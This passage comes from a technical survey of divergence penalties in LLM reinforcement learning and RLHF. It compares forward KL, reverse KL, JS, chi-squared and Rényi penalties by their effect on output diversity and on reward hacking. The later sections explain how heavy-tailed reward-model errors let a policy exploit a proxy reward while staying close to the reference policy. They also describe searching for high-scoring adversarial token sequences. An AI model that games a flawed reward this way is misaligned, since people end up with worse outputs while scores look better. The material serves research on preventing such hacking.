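Under forward KL, the loss for a stored answer y is ln P(y) − ln Q(y). Since P does not change, the gradient is −∇ln Q(y), exactly as in supervised fine-tuning on that answer. For JS, let u = Q(y)/P(y). The loss and its gradient are:

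½ u ln u − ½ (u + 1) ln[(u + 1)/2]

½ u ln[2u/(1 + u)] ∇ln Q(y)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) gradient is zero when a stored answer's probability has not changed. It raises the probability if the answer has become rarer and lowers it if the answer has become more common. Forward KL keeps raising a stored answer's probability, no matter how likely the answer already is.

The table gives the results for Llama. "Greedy" is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. Spider is a second SQL dataset, which Li and colleagues used only for testing. The mathematics column gives pass@k for the same SQL-trained models, averaged over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a looser upper limit on each update. Neither the GRPO run nor the DAPO run had a KL penalty.

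| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

All the trained models fell below the base model's pass@16 on both SQL datasets. On Bird, the reverse and forward KL models scored about the same. They differed much more in mathematics, where the reverse KL model lost almost 12 points and the two DPH-RL models lost essentially nothing. About three fifths of the mathematics gap between reverse and forward KL comes from two contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have only 70 problems.

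DAPO is the best baseline for the reverse KL run, which used DAPO's settings and added the penalty. Compared with DAPO, reverse KL raised pass@16 by 2.8 points on Bird and 3.9 on Spider, but lowered the mathematics average by 4.2. So on SQL, the reverse KL penalty preserved more diversity than using no penalty, even though it is supposed to cause the narrowing.

Li and colleagues also trained models on mathematics directly. For Llama, average pass@k fell from 55.06 to 49.64 with reverse KL, but only to 54.44 with forward KL and 54.23 with JS. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 65.39 to 68.01 with reverse KL, 70.39 with forward KL and 70.74 with JS. Training with a reverse KL penalty therefore does not always reduce pass@k, but forward KL and JS gave higher scores with both models.

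Li and colleagues measured variety more directly. They built a model that answered SQL questions in five distinct styles, trained it further, and counted the styles among 32 answers to each question. After training with reverse KL, most outputs were in a single style, while with forward KL the model kept several.

### What changed besides the divergence

Li and colleagues' forward and reverse KL runs differ in their data as well as in their divergence. According to an appendix to the paper, both runs gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. The reverse KL baseline applied the penalty to all prompts and trained on rewards for all of them. The forward KL version applied the penalty only to mastered prompts, trained on rewards only for unmastered ones, and added stored correct answers from the reference policy. The paper describes the forward KL version as a form of experience replay, an established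 technique that limits forgetting by retraining a model on old examples.

The stored answers also carry information about the reward, because Li and colleagues kept only correct ones. Forward KL on these answers pulls the model towards the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, whereas the baseline's penalty pulls it towards the whole reference policy, including its mistakes.

The baseline may not have used reverse KL. Li and colleagues write only that it is "consistent with the standard GRPO implementation". In standard GRPO, the K3 estimator is part of the loss, and its gradient at each token is that of forward KL. If the baseline followed that design, the experiment compared a forward KL penalty on the model's own answers with one on stored correct answers, so the direction of the KL could not explain the result. The experiment on five styles has the same problem.

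Li and colleagues also tested α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, using the DPH-RL split, stored answers and a weight of 0.01. At α = 0.2, close to reverse KL, the mathematics average was 57.90. This was 9.45 points above the reverse KL baseline, three quarters of the gap between that baseline and forward KL. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the changed training procedure rather than the choice of divergence.

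Within the α series, the direction had a smaller effect. From α = 0.2 to α = 0.8, pass@16 rose from 69.1 to 70.4 on Bird and from 80.1 to 83.6 on Spider. The mathematics average dipped to 56.62 at α = 0.5 and then rose to 58.82. Because these runs share the same data and weight, they are the best-controlled evidence in the paper that divergences closer to forward KL preserve more diversity.

The full forward KL run scored higher still, but it is not a fair end point for the series. For a stored answer, the α losses have the gradient [(u − u^(1−α))/α] ∇ln Q(y), which is zero when u = 1, whereas the forward KL loss has a constant factor of −1. If the answer's probability has fallen by 10%, the factor at α = 0.8 is about −0.1, so the forward KL gradient is about ten times as large at the same weight. This difference would average to zero over unfiltered samples from the reference policy, as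 the r − 1 term in K3 does, but it does not average to zero over one fixed, correct answer per prompt.

With a JS weight of 0.2, the model scored 84.1 on Spider, compared with 76.7 for DAPO. With a weight of 0.01, it still scored 80.8, even though the divergence loss was very weak and the main remaining difference from DAPO was that the model no longer trained on rewards for mastered prompts. Leaving those prompts out of the reward training may therefore account for more than half of the improvement on Spider.

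With JS fixed at that weight, Li and colleagues also varied the threshold for mastery. Requiring all eight answers to be correct left 692 mastered prompts, but they kept all eight answers for each. Pass@16 rose to 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider. When they put every prompt in both sets, pass@16 reached 76.6 on Bird, above the base model's score, and 90.3 on Spider. Greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO. These changes in the data moved pass@16 on Spider by up to 6.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the choice between JS and forward KL.

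DPH-RL is still a useful method. It outperformed the baselines in SQL and mathematics with two model families, and a 32-billion-parameter SQL model trained with it kept a higher pass@16 than the same model trained with GRPO or DAPO. But the experiments support rehearsing correct answers much more clearly than they support forward KL. An experiment testing the direction alone would have to give reverse KL the same split and the same access to stored answers, and use an estimator whose gradient is that of reverse KL.

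### The optimal policy under each direction

GX-Chen and colleagues question the explanation. They ask which policy would maximize the reward minus the penalty if training worked perfectly. If that policy is narrow, a narrow model is the correct result of optimizing that objective.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. The derivative of the objective with respect to Q(y) must therefore have the same value for every answer. With a reverse KL penalty, this means

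R(y) − β ln[Q(y)/P(y)] − β = constant

and solving for Q gives the RLHF target from the first section:

Q*(y) = P(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a forward KL penalty, the condition is

R(y) + β P(y)/Q(y) = Λ

which gives

Q*(y) = β P(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is the only number greater than the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula assumes that the reference policy gives nonzero probability to at least one answer with the highest reward.

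In both solutions, two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio:

Q*(y₁)/Q*(y₂) = P(y₁)/P(y₂)

The weight β cancels, so if the reference policy produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whichever direction of KL is used and however strong the penalty is. The same holds for JS, because Q*(y)/P(y) depends only on the reward in Wang and colleagues' formula. At the optimum, forward KL and JS therefore cannot make a model's correct answers more varied, relative to one another, than reverse KL does.

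GRPO's objective is slightly different because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, this amounts on average to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This rescales the reward by the same factor for every answer to a prompt, so equally rewarded answers still keep the ratio of their probabilities.

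The direction of the KL matters more when rewards differ. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001. With reverse KL, the optimal ratio between them is exp(0.1/0.001) = exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, so the lower-scoring answer effectively disappears. With forward KL, the ratio is about 200, so the lower-scoring answer appears about once in 200 samples. Forward KL preserves more diversity here, but the optimal policy is still heavily concentrated on one answer.

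A reward model that scores chat responses on a continuous scale will produce many gaps of this size, including between answers that people would consider equally good. With such rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues argue, the strength of the penalty has more influence on diversity than its direction. Under reverse KL, two answers are equally likely at the optimum when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [ln P(y₁) − ln P(y₂)]

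In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and a rare answer had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the common answer was more likely under the trained policy at β = 0.15, and the rare answer was more likely at β = 0.10.

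This theory explains why training does not spread probability evenly over correct answers, but not why pass@k falls below the base model's. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy is always more likely than the reference policy to answer a training problem correctly. If the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal success rate is 99.6% under reverse KL and 90.1% under forward KL, so pass@k would rise under both. The losses that Li and colleagues measured must come from something this analysis of the optimal policy doesn't cover, such as unfinished training, noise from sampling a limited number of answers, or effects on test problems not used in training.

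An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training itself can remove diversity. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between the numbers 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They varied β and the random seed, and in all but one run the model ended up giving a single answer. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept giving both answers in their original ratio, so any run that settled on 2 not only departed from that policy but also reversed the base model's preference. Sampling noise is a plausible cause, because the rewards favour neither number and, with a weak penalty, chance can shift the policy towards one until the other hardly appears.

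### Changing the reward to restore diversity

If the objective determines the optimal policy, a researcher can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards of good answers and leaves the penalty alone. In each batch, the program finds the answers with a reward of at least a threshold τ. Among these, it picks as the anchor z the one that is most likely under the reference policy. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

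R(z) + β [ln P(z) − ln P(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Inserting the new reward into the reverse KL solution cancels P(y), so every good answer has the same probability at the optimum. The bonus can be very small. With β = 0.01, a correct answer 15 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.01 × ln 15, or about 0.027, on top of a reward of 1.

On the task of choosing between 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned the format and gave both numbers about equally often. MARA also achieved a better trade-off between reward and variety than ordinary training with either forward or reverse KL. Forward KL without MARA did not fix the lack of variety.

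GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then scored its answers to creative questions with a different reward model. The table compares MARA with GRPO and RLOO. The last column gives the estimated number of distinct ideas in ten answers to the same question.

| Training | Reward on test questions | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct ideas |
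|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's lead on that measure could be noise. Semantic diversity, which compares the meanings of whole answers, did not recover in any of the trained models. MARA's effect on realistic tasks therefore looks modest.

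The forward KL version of MARA matched or beat the reverse KL version on every measure in the table. This is some evidence against the view that direction is secondary, although the difference in distinct ideas, 0.48, is only about twice the standard error of either figure and could still be noise. The comparison does not include a forward KL run without MARA, so it does not show whether the direction helps by itself in this setting.

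In a third test, GX-Chen and colleagues used MARA to train models that propose drug molecules. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, the number of unique molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. A broader measure of structural variety fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and hardly changed on the second. MARA makes good answers equally likely but doesn't account for how different they are from one another, so a model can meet its objective by producing many small variations on one molecule.

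### Ablations with opposite results

Two other papers switched the direction of KL within a single method and reached opposite conclusions. One is *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. In its comparison on six mathematics benchmarks, described in the previous section, reverse KL mostly scored higher. On MATH500, reverse KL scored 84.82 and forward KL scored 75.62. The exception was AIME 2025, where reverse KL scored 11.76 and forward KL scored 18.94. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for this kind of reasoning.

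A small change to the estimator had at least as large an effect. In two more runs, the program centred the K3 term by subtracting an average KL value from it. The reverse KL score on MATH500 fell from 84.82 to 68.27, below the 75.21 that forward KL reached with the same adjustment. If a change like this can reverse the gaps between single runs of a small model, those gaps are weak evidence about the direction of KL.

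There is also some doubt about what the forward KL run penalized. The model wrote its own training answers, and the paper gives two formulas for the forward K3 estimator. With r = P(x)/Q(x), one is r ln r − r + 1, which does average to forward KL over the model's own text. The other is 1/r + ln r − 1, which averages to forward KL only over text from the reference policy. Over the model's own text, it averages to

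χ²(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖P)

In the two-token example from the previous section, this formula gives 0.272, while the forward KL is 0.511. The paper does not specify which formula the comparison used. If it used the one that gives 0.272, the result is little evidence about forward KL.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that forward KL was clearly better, but they measured it from a different distribution. They wanted to preserve words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning but which GRPO gradually stops the model from using when it is uncertain. A general entropy bonus lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 57.43% to 50.40%, because it also encouraged irrelevant words.

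Their method, Lp-Reg, compares the model with a filtered copy of itself. At each position, the copy removes every token whose probability is no more than 2% of the most likely token's, and scales up the rest to sum to one. The penalty, forward KL from the copy to the model, applies only if the sampled token is among the least likely 1% in the batch, survives the filter, and belongs to an answer that scored below its group's average. It protects the token's probability from being pushed towards zero. Average accuracy was 60.17%, compared with 57.51% for the best alternative.

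When Huang and colleagues reversed the KL, performance was much worse. They explain that reverse KL forces the model to imitate an imperfect copy too strictly, while forward KL only stops it from dropping plausible tokens. A simpler reason may be that reverse KL is infinite here, because the copy gives zero probability to tokens that the model can still produce. A program has to clip or skip the infinite terms, and the result depends on how it does this. Forward KL is finite. When the copy comes from the current model, it equals −ln S, where S is the total probability of the tokens that survive the filter. If the filter removed 5% of the probability, that is about 0.05 nats.

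The table sets these comparisons side by side.

| Study | Distribution held fixed | Text for the penalty | Main measure | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reference policy | Stored correct answers for forward KL, the model's own for reverse KL | pass@k | Forward |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | Reference policy | The model's own | pass@16 | Reverse |
| Huang and colleagues | Filtered copy of the current model | The model's own, at selected rare tokens | Accuracy | Forward |

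Much of the conflict between Li and colleagues and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* may arise because they compute the forward KL penalty on text from different sources. Stored answers from the reference policy can include solutions that the model has stopped using, so a penalty computed on them can restore those solutions. The model's own text almost never contains them. A penalty computed on that text can still preserve alternatives for each next token, but only in contexts the model still reaches.

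It also matters whether the distribution the model is compared with is fixed. The reference policy is fixed, so a penalty towards it limits how far the model can move over the whole of training. Huang and colleagues' filtered copy changes along with the model, so it does not hold the model near its starting point. It protects rare tokens only while they are still above the filter's threshold. Its success with forward KL is therefore no reason to expect a forward KL penalty towards the reference policy to succeed too.

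## KL and chi-squared penalties when reward errors are heavy-tailed

In RLHF, developers estimate the reward with a model trained on a limited sample of human judgments, and its scores are less reliable on answers unlike those in the sample. Reward misspecification is the gap between this measured reward and what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward by exploiting that gap. The KL penalty is supposed to limit reward hacking by keeping the model near the reference policy, whose answers the reward model scores fairly accurately.

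Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the protection from a KL penalty can fail completely. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer (its "utility") and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding a high value t. As t grows, a light tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, while a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every such exponential. The normal distribution has light tails, and a tail that follows a power law such as t^(−3) is heavy. Between t = 10 and t = 20, e^(−t) falls by a factor of about 22,000, but t^(−3) falls only by a factor of 8.

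### Unlimited reward at vanishing KL

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy P, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a reverse KL below ε.

A power law shows why. Let the reference policy produce answers with reward above t with probability p = t^(−k), where k > 1 so that the average reward is finite. Build a new policy Q by raising the total probability of these answers to δ and scaling down all the others, without changing the relative probabilities inside either group. The average reward rises by about δt or more. The ratio Q/P takes only two values, so the reverse KL is

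KL(Q‖P) = δ ln(δ/p) + (1 − δ) ln[(1 − δ)/(1 − p)]

The second term is about −δ, so the KL penalty is roughly δ ln(δ/p). If δ = t^(−1/2), then as t increases, the gain is √t, which grows without limit, and the penalty is (k − ½) ln t / √t, which goes to zero.

With t = 10^6 and k = 3, the high-scoring answers have a reference probability of 10^(−18), and the new policy gives one of them once in a thousand attempts. The average reward rises by 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 1,000 nats.

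Increasing the KL penalty weight β does not help, because a policy can make expected reward arbitrarily large while its KL divergence from the base policy P approaches zero. The RLHF target distribution, proportional to P(x)·exp(r(x)/β), does not exist here because the sum of that expression over x is infinite for every β.

If utility has light tails, its average must approach the reference policy's average as the KL approaches zero, so the real gain is zero in the limit. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimization achieves nothing, and the new model is almost always indistinguishable from the old one. But the theorem applies equally to losses, so if the harm from bad answers has a heavy tail, a tiny KL doesn't limit the average harm either.

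The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A model learns from answers it samples, and the reference policy would need about 10^18 attempts to produce one of the answers in the example. Training could still reach such a policy gradually if moderately rare answers earned moderately high rewards. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and they think reward and KL are more likely to both become large.

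### The same shift under other measures

The other divergences have very different values for the same change. The table gives the approximate formula for each and its value in the example.

| Measure | Approximate cost | t = 10^6, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | δ ln(δ/p) | 0.034 |
| Forward KL | δ | 0.001 |
| Total variation | δ | 0.001 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ δ ln 2 | 0.00035 |
| Chi-squared | δ²/p | 10^12 |

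The forward KL, TV and JS penalties don't depend on how rare the high-scoring answers were under the reference policy. Forward KL is small because the new policy keeps almost all of the reference policy's behavior. So even if forward KL helps diversity, it protects less than reverse KL against this kind of hacking. The table omits the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the chosen distance between answers.

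Chi-squared is the exception because it divides by p. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a general limit on the gain. Writing E_P and E_Q for averages under the two policies,

E_Q[R] − E_P[R] = Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x) − 1] [R(x) − E_P[R]] ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P) × Var_P(R))

A policy with a small chi-squared divergence can therefore gain only a little reward if the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. For example, if the reward under the reference policy is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability t^(−3), its variance is 0.75. Any policy that raises the expected reward by 1,000 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.3 million.

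If k is below 2, the variance is infinite and chi-squared fails too. For k = 1.5 and δ = t^(−0.9), the gain grows as t^0.1 while chi-squared shrinks as t^(−0.3). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family that includes stricter penalties, the Rényi divergences:

D_α(Q‖P) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)]^α

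The Rényi divergence of order α approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, and it equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. In the example, it rises from 0.034 to 27.6 between those two orders. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, bounding the divergence of order α limits the gain whenever the average of |R|^(α/(α−1)) is finite, so higher orders work with heavier tails. Order 4 requires only that the average of |R|^(4/3) be finite, which it is for k = 1.5.

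Zhang and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ). These are heavy when θ is below 1, though still lighter than any power law. They also derive the best policy for a fixed Rényi budget. At order 2, it is

Q*(y) ∝ P(y) × max(R(y) − c, 0)

where the budget determines the threshold c. An answer whose reward is twice as far above c gets twice the boost. Under a KL budget the boost is exponential in the reward, so a single extreme score can dominate.

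### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which they scored with Starling. To judge the tails, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power law from the largest values. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle at one number.

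Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for text generated by Llama both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The text generated by Llama is the more relevant test, because no one uses random tokens as a reference policy.

Sampling provides little information about very rare answers, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. In the power-law example, a reward gain of 1,000 required a KL divergence of 0.03 nats.

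This is good evidence that these two models are not easy to hack catastrophically, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. A reward model with a limited context length scores a finite number of texts, so its scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail. The important question is whether they follow one up to very large values.

Developers can also avoid the problem by bounding the reward. The right-or-wrong rewards in the mathematics experiments of earlier sections have no tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a reward can misspecify it. An agent that trades shares, for example, should care about the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one, which clipping can erase.

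A KL penalty can also fail when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes utility grow without limit if utility and error are both light-tailed, utility has no upper bound, and the two are independent. Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only for answers with utility between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2. As the required score (utility plus error) rises, almost every answer that reaches it comes from this mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why optimizing against a small reward model eventually lowered true quality in earlier experiments.

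### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, address errors that need be neither heavy-tailed nor independent of quality. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on answer y, and let ε² be its mean square under the reference policy. Cauchy-Schwarz then limits the error under any other policy:

E_Q|e(y)| ≤ √((1 + χ²(Q‖P)) × ε²)

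If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and chi-squared is 3, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2. KL and the mean square error alone do not imply such a limit, and the power-law example with k = 3 is a counterexample.

Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one function in DPO. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimizes

−ln σ(β ln[Q(y⁺)/P(y⁺)] − β ln[Q(y⁻)/P(y⁻)])

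where σ is the logistic function. χPO replaces each ln z with φ(z) = z + ln z. It also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because DPO has to recover an answer's reward from its probability. This is impossible when the probability is zero, which a pure chi-squared penalty allows in the optimal policy. They therefore add reverse KL to chi-squared, with f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z ln z, whose derivative is φ(z). Their chi-squared is half the one defined in the first section.

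The extra z greatly reduces how far the model has to move from the reference policy. Suppose the preferences imply that one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, β is 0.05, and the rejected answer keeps its reference probability. To represent the difference, DPO has to make the preferred answer about 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while χPO has to make it only about 18 times as likely.

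The guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy π*. Let C = 1 + χ²(π*‖P), which measures how well the reference policy's answers cover those of π*. With n preference pairs and N candidate policies, the trained model's expected reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V e^(2R_max) √(C ln(N/ρ)/n)

V limits the reward differences that the candidate policies can imply, and ρ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Comparable bounds for DPO depend on the largest C among the candidate policies, so a single badly covered policy can make them useless even if the policy of interest is well covered.

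The result assumes that rewards are bounded, that the candidate policies include the optimal one for the penalized objective, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards. The best β also depends on C, which developers do not know.

For long answers, the guarantee is meaningful only for policies very close to the reference. The required number of preference pairs grows in proportion to C, and since 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference has a C of at least 22,000. Small changes per token easily add up to 10 nats over a long answer.

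### Where DPO and χPO differ in practice

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time and each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is again the number of preference pairs. The fourth answer has the remaining probability. The safe answer has reward ½. One of the rare answers has reward 1 and the other 0, but the data may well contain neither, in which case the learner can't tell which is which.

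Suppose the learner guesses wrongly, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The optimal policy under DPO's penalty then gives the worthless rare answer 95.7% of the time, compared with about 0.5% under χPO's penalty. Part of this gap arises because the same β restrains the policy much more in χPO. With β = 0.15, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the time, which is still less than χPO's 99.4% at β = 0.05.

The same caution applies to the language model experiment. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

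| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the standard errors. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. This robustness is valuable because developers often can't measure true quality well enough to know when to stop training. But χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL at the same β. Since the experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal KL, we can't tell how much of χPO's advantage comes from the shape of its penalty rather than its strength.

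### A theory for general f-divergences

Wu and colleagues analyse online RLHF, which keeps collecting new human preferences during training. They prove that for a broad class of f-divergences, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as ln T. This is the same class as for f-DPO, so it excludes pure chi-squared but includes chi-squared mixed with KL.

The choice of f changes a constant in the bound. For an answer with ratio z = Q/P, the relevant quantity is 1/(z f″(z)), which measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to an error in its reward. This is 1 for reverse KL, z for forward KL, and 1/(1 + 2z) for the mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared, f(z) = z ln z + (z − 1)². When an answer is ten times as common as under the reference policy (z = 10), the response to a further small error is 10 under forward KL and 1/21 under the mixture.

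The case for chi-squared is weaker because the bound uses the largest value over all answers. Under the mixture, that value belongs to the answer that the policy has suppressed most. If that answer's z is near zero, the constant is just below 1, almost the same as for reverse KL. The theory also measures each shortfall on an objective that includes the penalty, so a smaller shortfall under one divergence does not imply a better model by human standards.

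Wu and colleagues also propose collecting preferences on the answers whose probabilities are most sensitive to reward errors. In simulations with ten possible actions, this method worked better than their other one, which adds a bonus for uncertain answers. The mixture also gave smaller shortfalls than reverse KL. Rewards in the theory lie between 0 and 1, so neither result concerns heavy tails.

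### Tests against reward hacking

Best-of-N is a simple way to optimize against a reward model without training the policy. It samples N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two answers have equal scores, its reverse KL from the reference policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N and its chi-squared is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). Going from N = 10 to N = 1,000 raises KL from 1.4 to 5.9 nats and chi-squared from 4.3 to 499. The chi-squared limit on the average reward error scales with the square root of chi-squared, so it rises about tenfold.

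In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N grew. Their alternative applies a chi-squared penalty by accepting or rejecting sampled answers, and its accuracy did not fall as N grew. They also prove that no method with the same information can guarantee a shortfall below ¼√(Cε²). This supports chi-squared more strongly than an upper bound alone would, because it shows that the dependence on C is unavoidable when only the reward model's mean square error is known.

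Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared the penalties directly during reinforcement learning. They assume that the measured reward has correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²(Q‖P))]

The subtracted term is an upper limit on how much of the measured gain can come from the part of the measured reward that is uncorrelated with the true reward. If r is 0.8, a measured gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 when chi-squared is 1, but guarantees no true gain when chi-squared is 4.

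The experiments covered five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, RLHF and a small grid world. In the RLHF test, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The penalties applied either to the policy's actions in each situation or to its occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions it encounters over time. The two are equivalent for a chatbot giving single answers. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method.

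| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
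| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Having some penalty mattered most. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. In insulin dosing, changing which distributions the penalty compared improved the result by about 25,000, while switching from KL to chi-squared on the occupancy measure improved it by 1,300. Only the grid world showed a large advantage for chi-squared. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on situations alone scored best, at −10.24. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty weights, which developers can't do in practice.

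None of these environments was built to have heavy-tailed errors. Zhang and colleagues created such errors because available reward models looked roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They used GRPO to train language models on rewards they had transformed to have heavier tails, and separately on rewards that could be attacked with particular token sequences. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme scores better than KL did and kept the measured reward more closely aligned with a separate reward that represented true quality. The experiments support the predicted mechanism but don't show how often real reward models have such tails.

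Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) retested the chi-squared occupancy penalty in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and found that policies trained with it still reached situations and took actions that never occur under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is infinite for such policies, so an exact penalty would have prevented this. But occupancy ratios can't be calculated directly in these environments, so a second network estimates them by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The original implementation had trained this network too little. Training it longer reduced the unfamiliar behaviour and improved the worst-case reward.

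Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the worst true reward compatible with the assumed correlation. For rewards scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the objective is

r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ²(Q‖P) − m²)

where m is the new policy's average measured reward. Subtracting m² removes the part of chi-squared that the measured gain itself requires. This method had the best worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. Worst-case reward is what it optimizes, however, and the evaluation excluded runs that reached situations unknown to the reference policy, which are the ones where the measured reward is least trustworthy.

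## Total variation and Wasserstein distances in training from rewards and preferences

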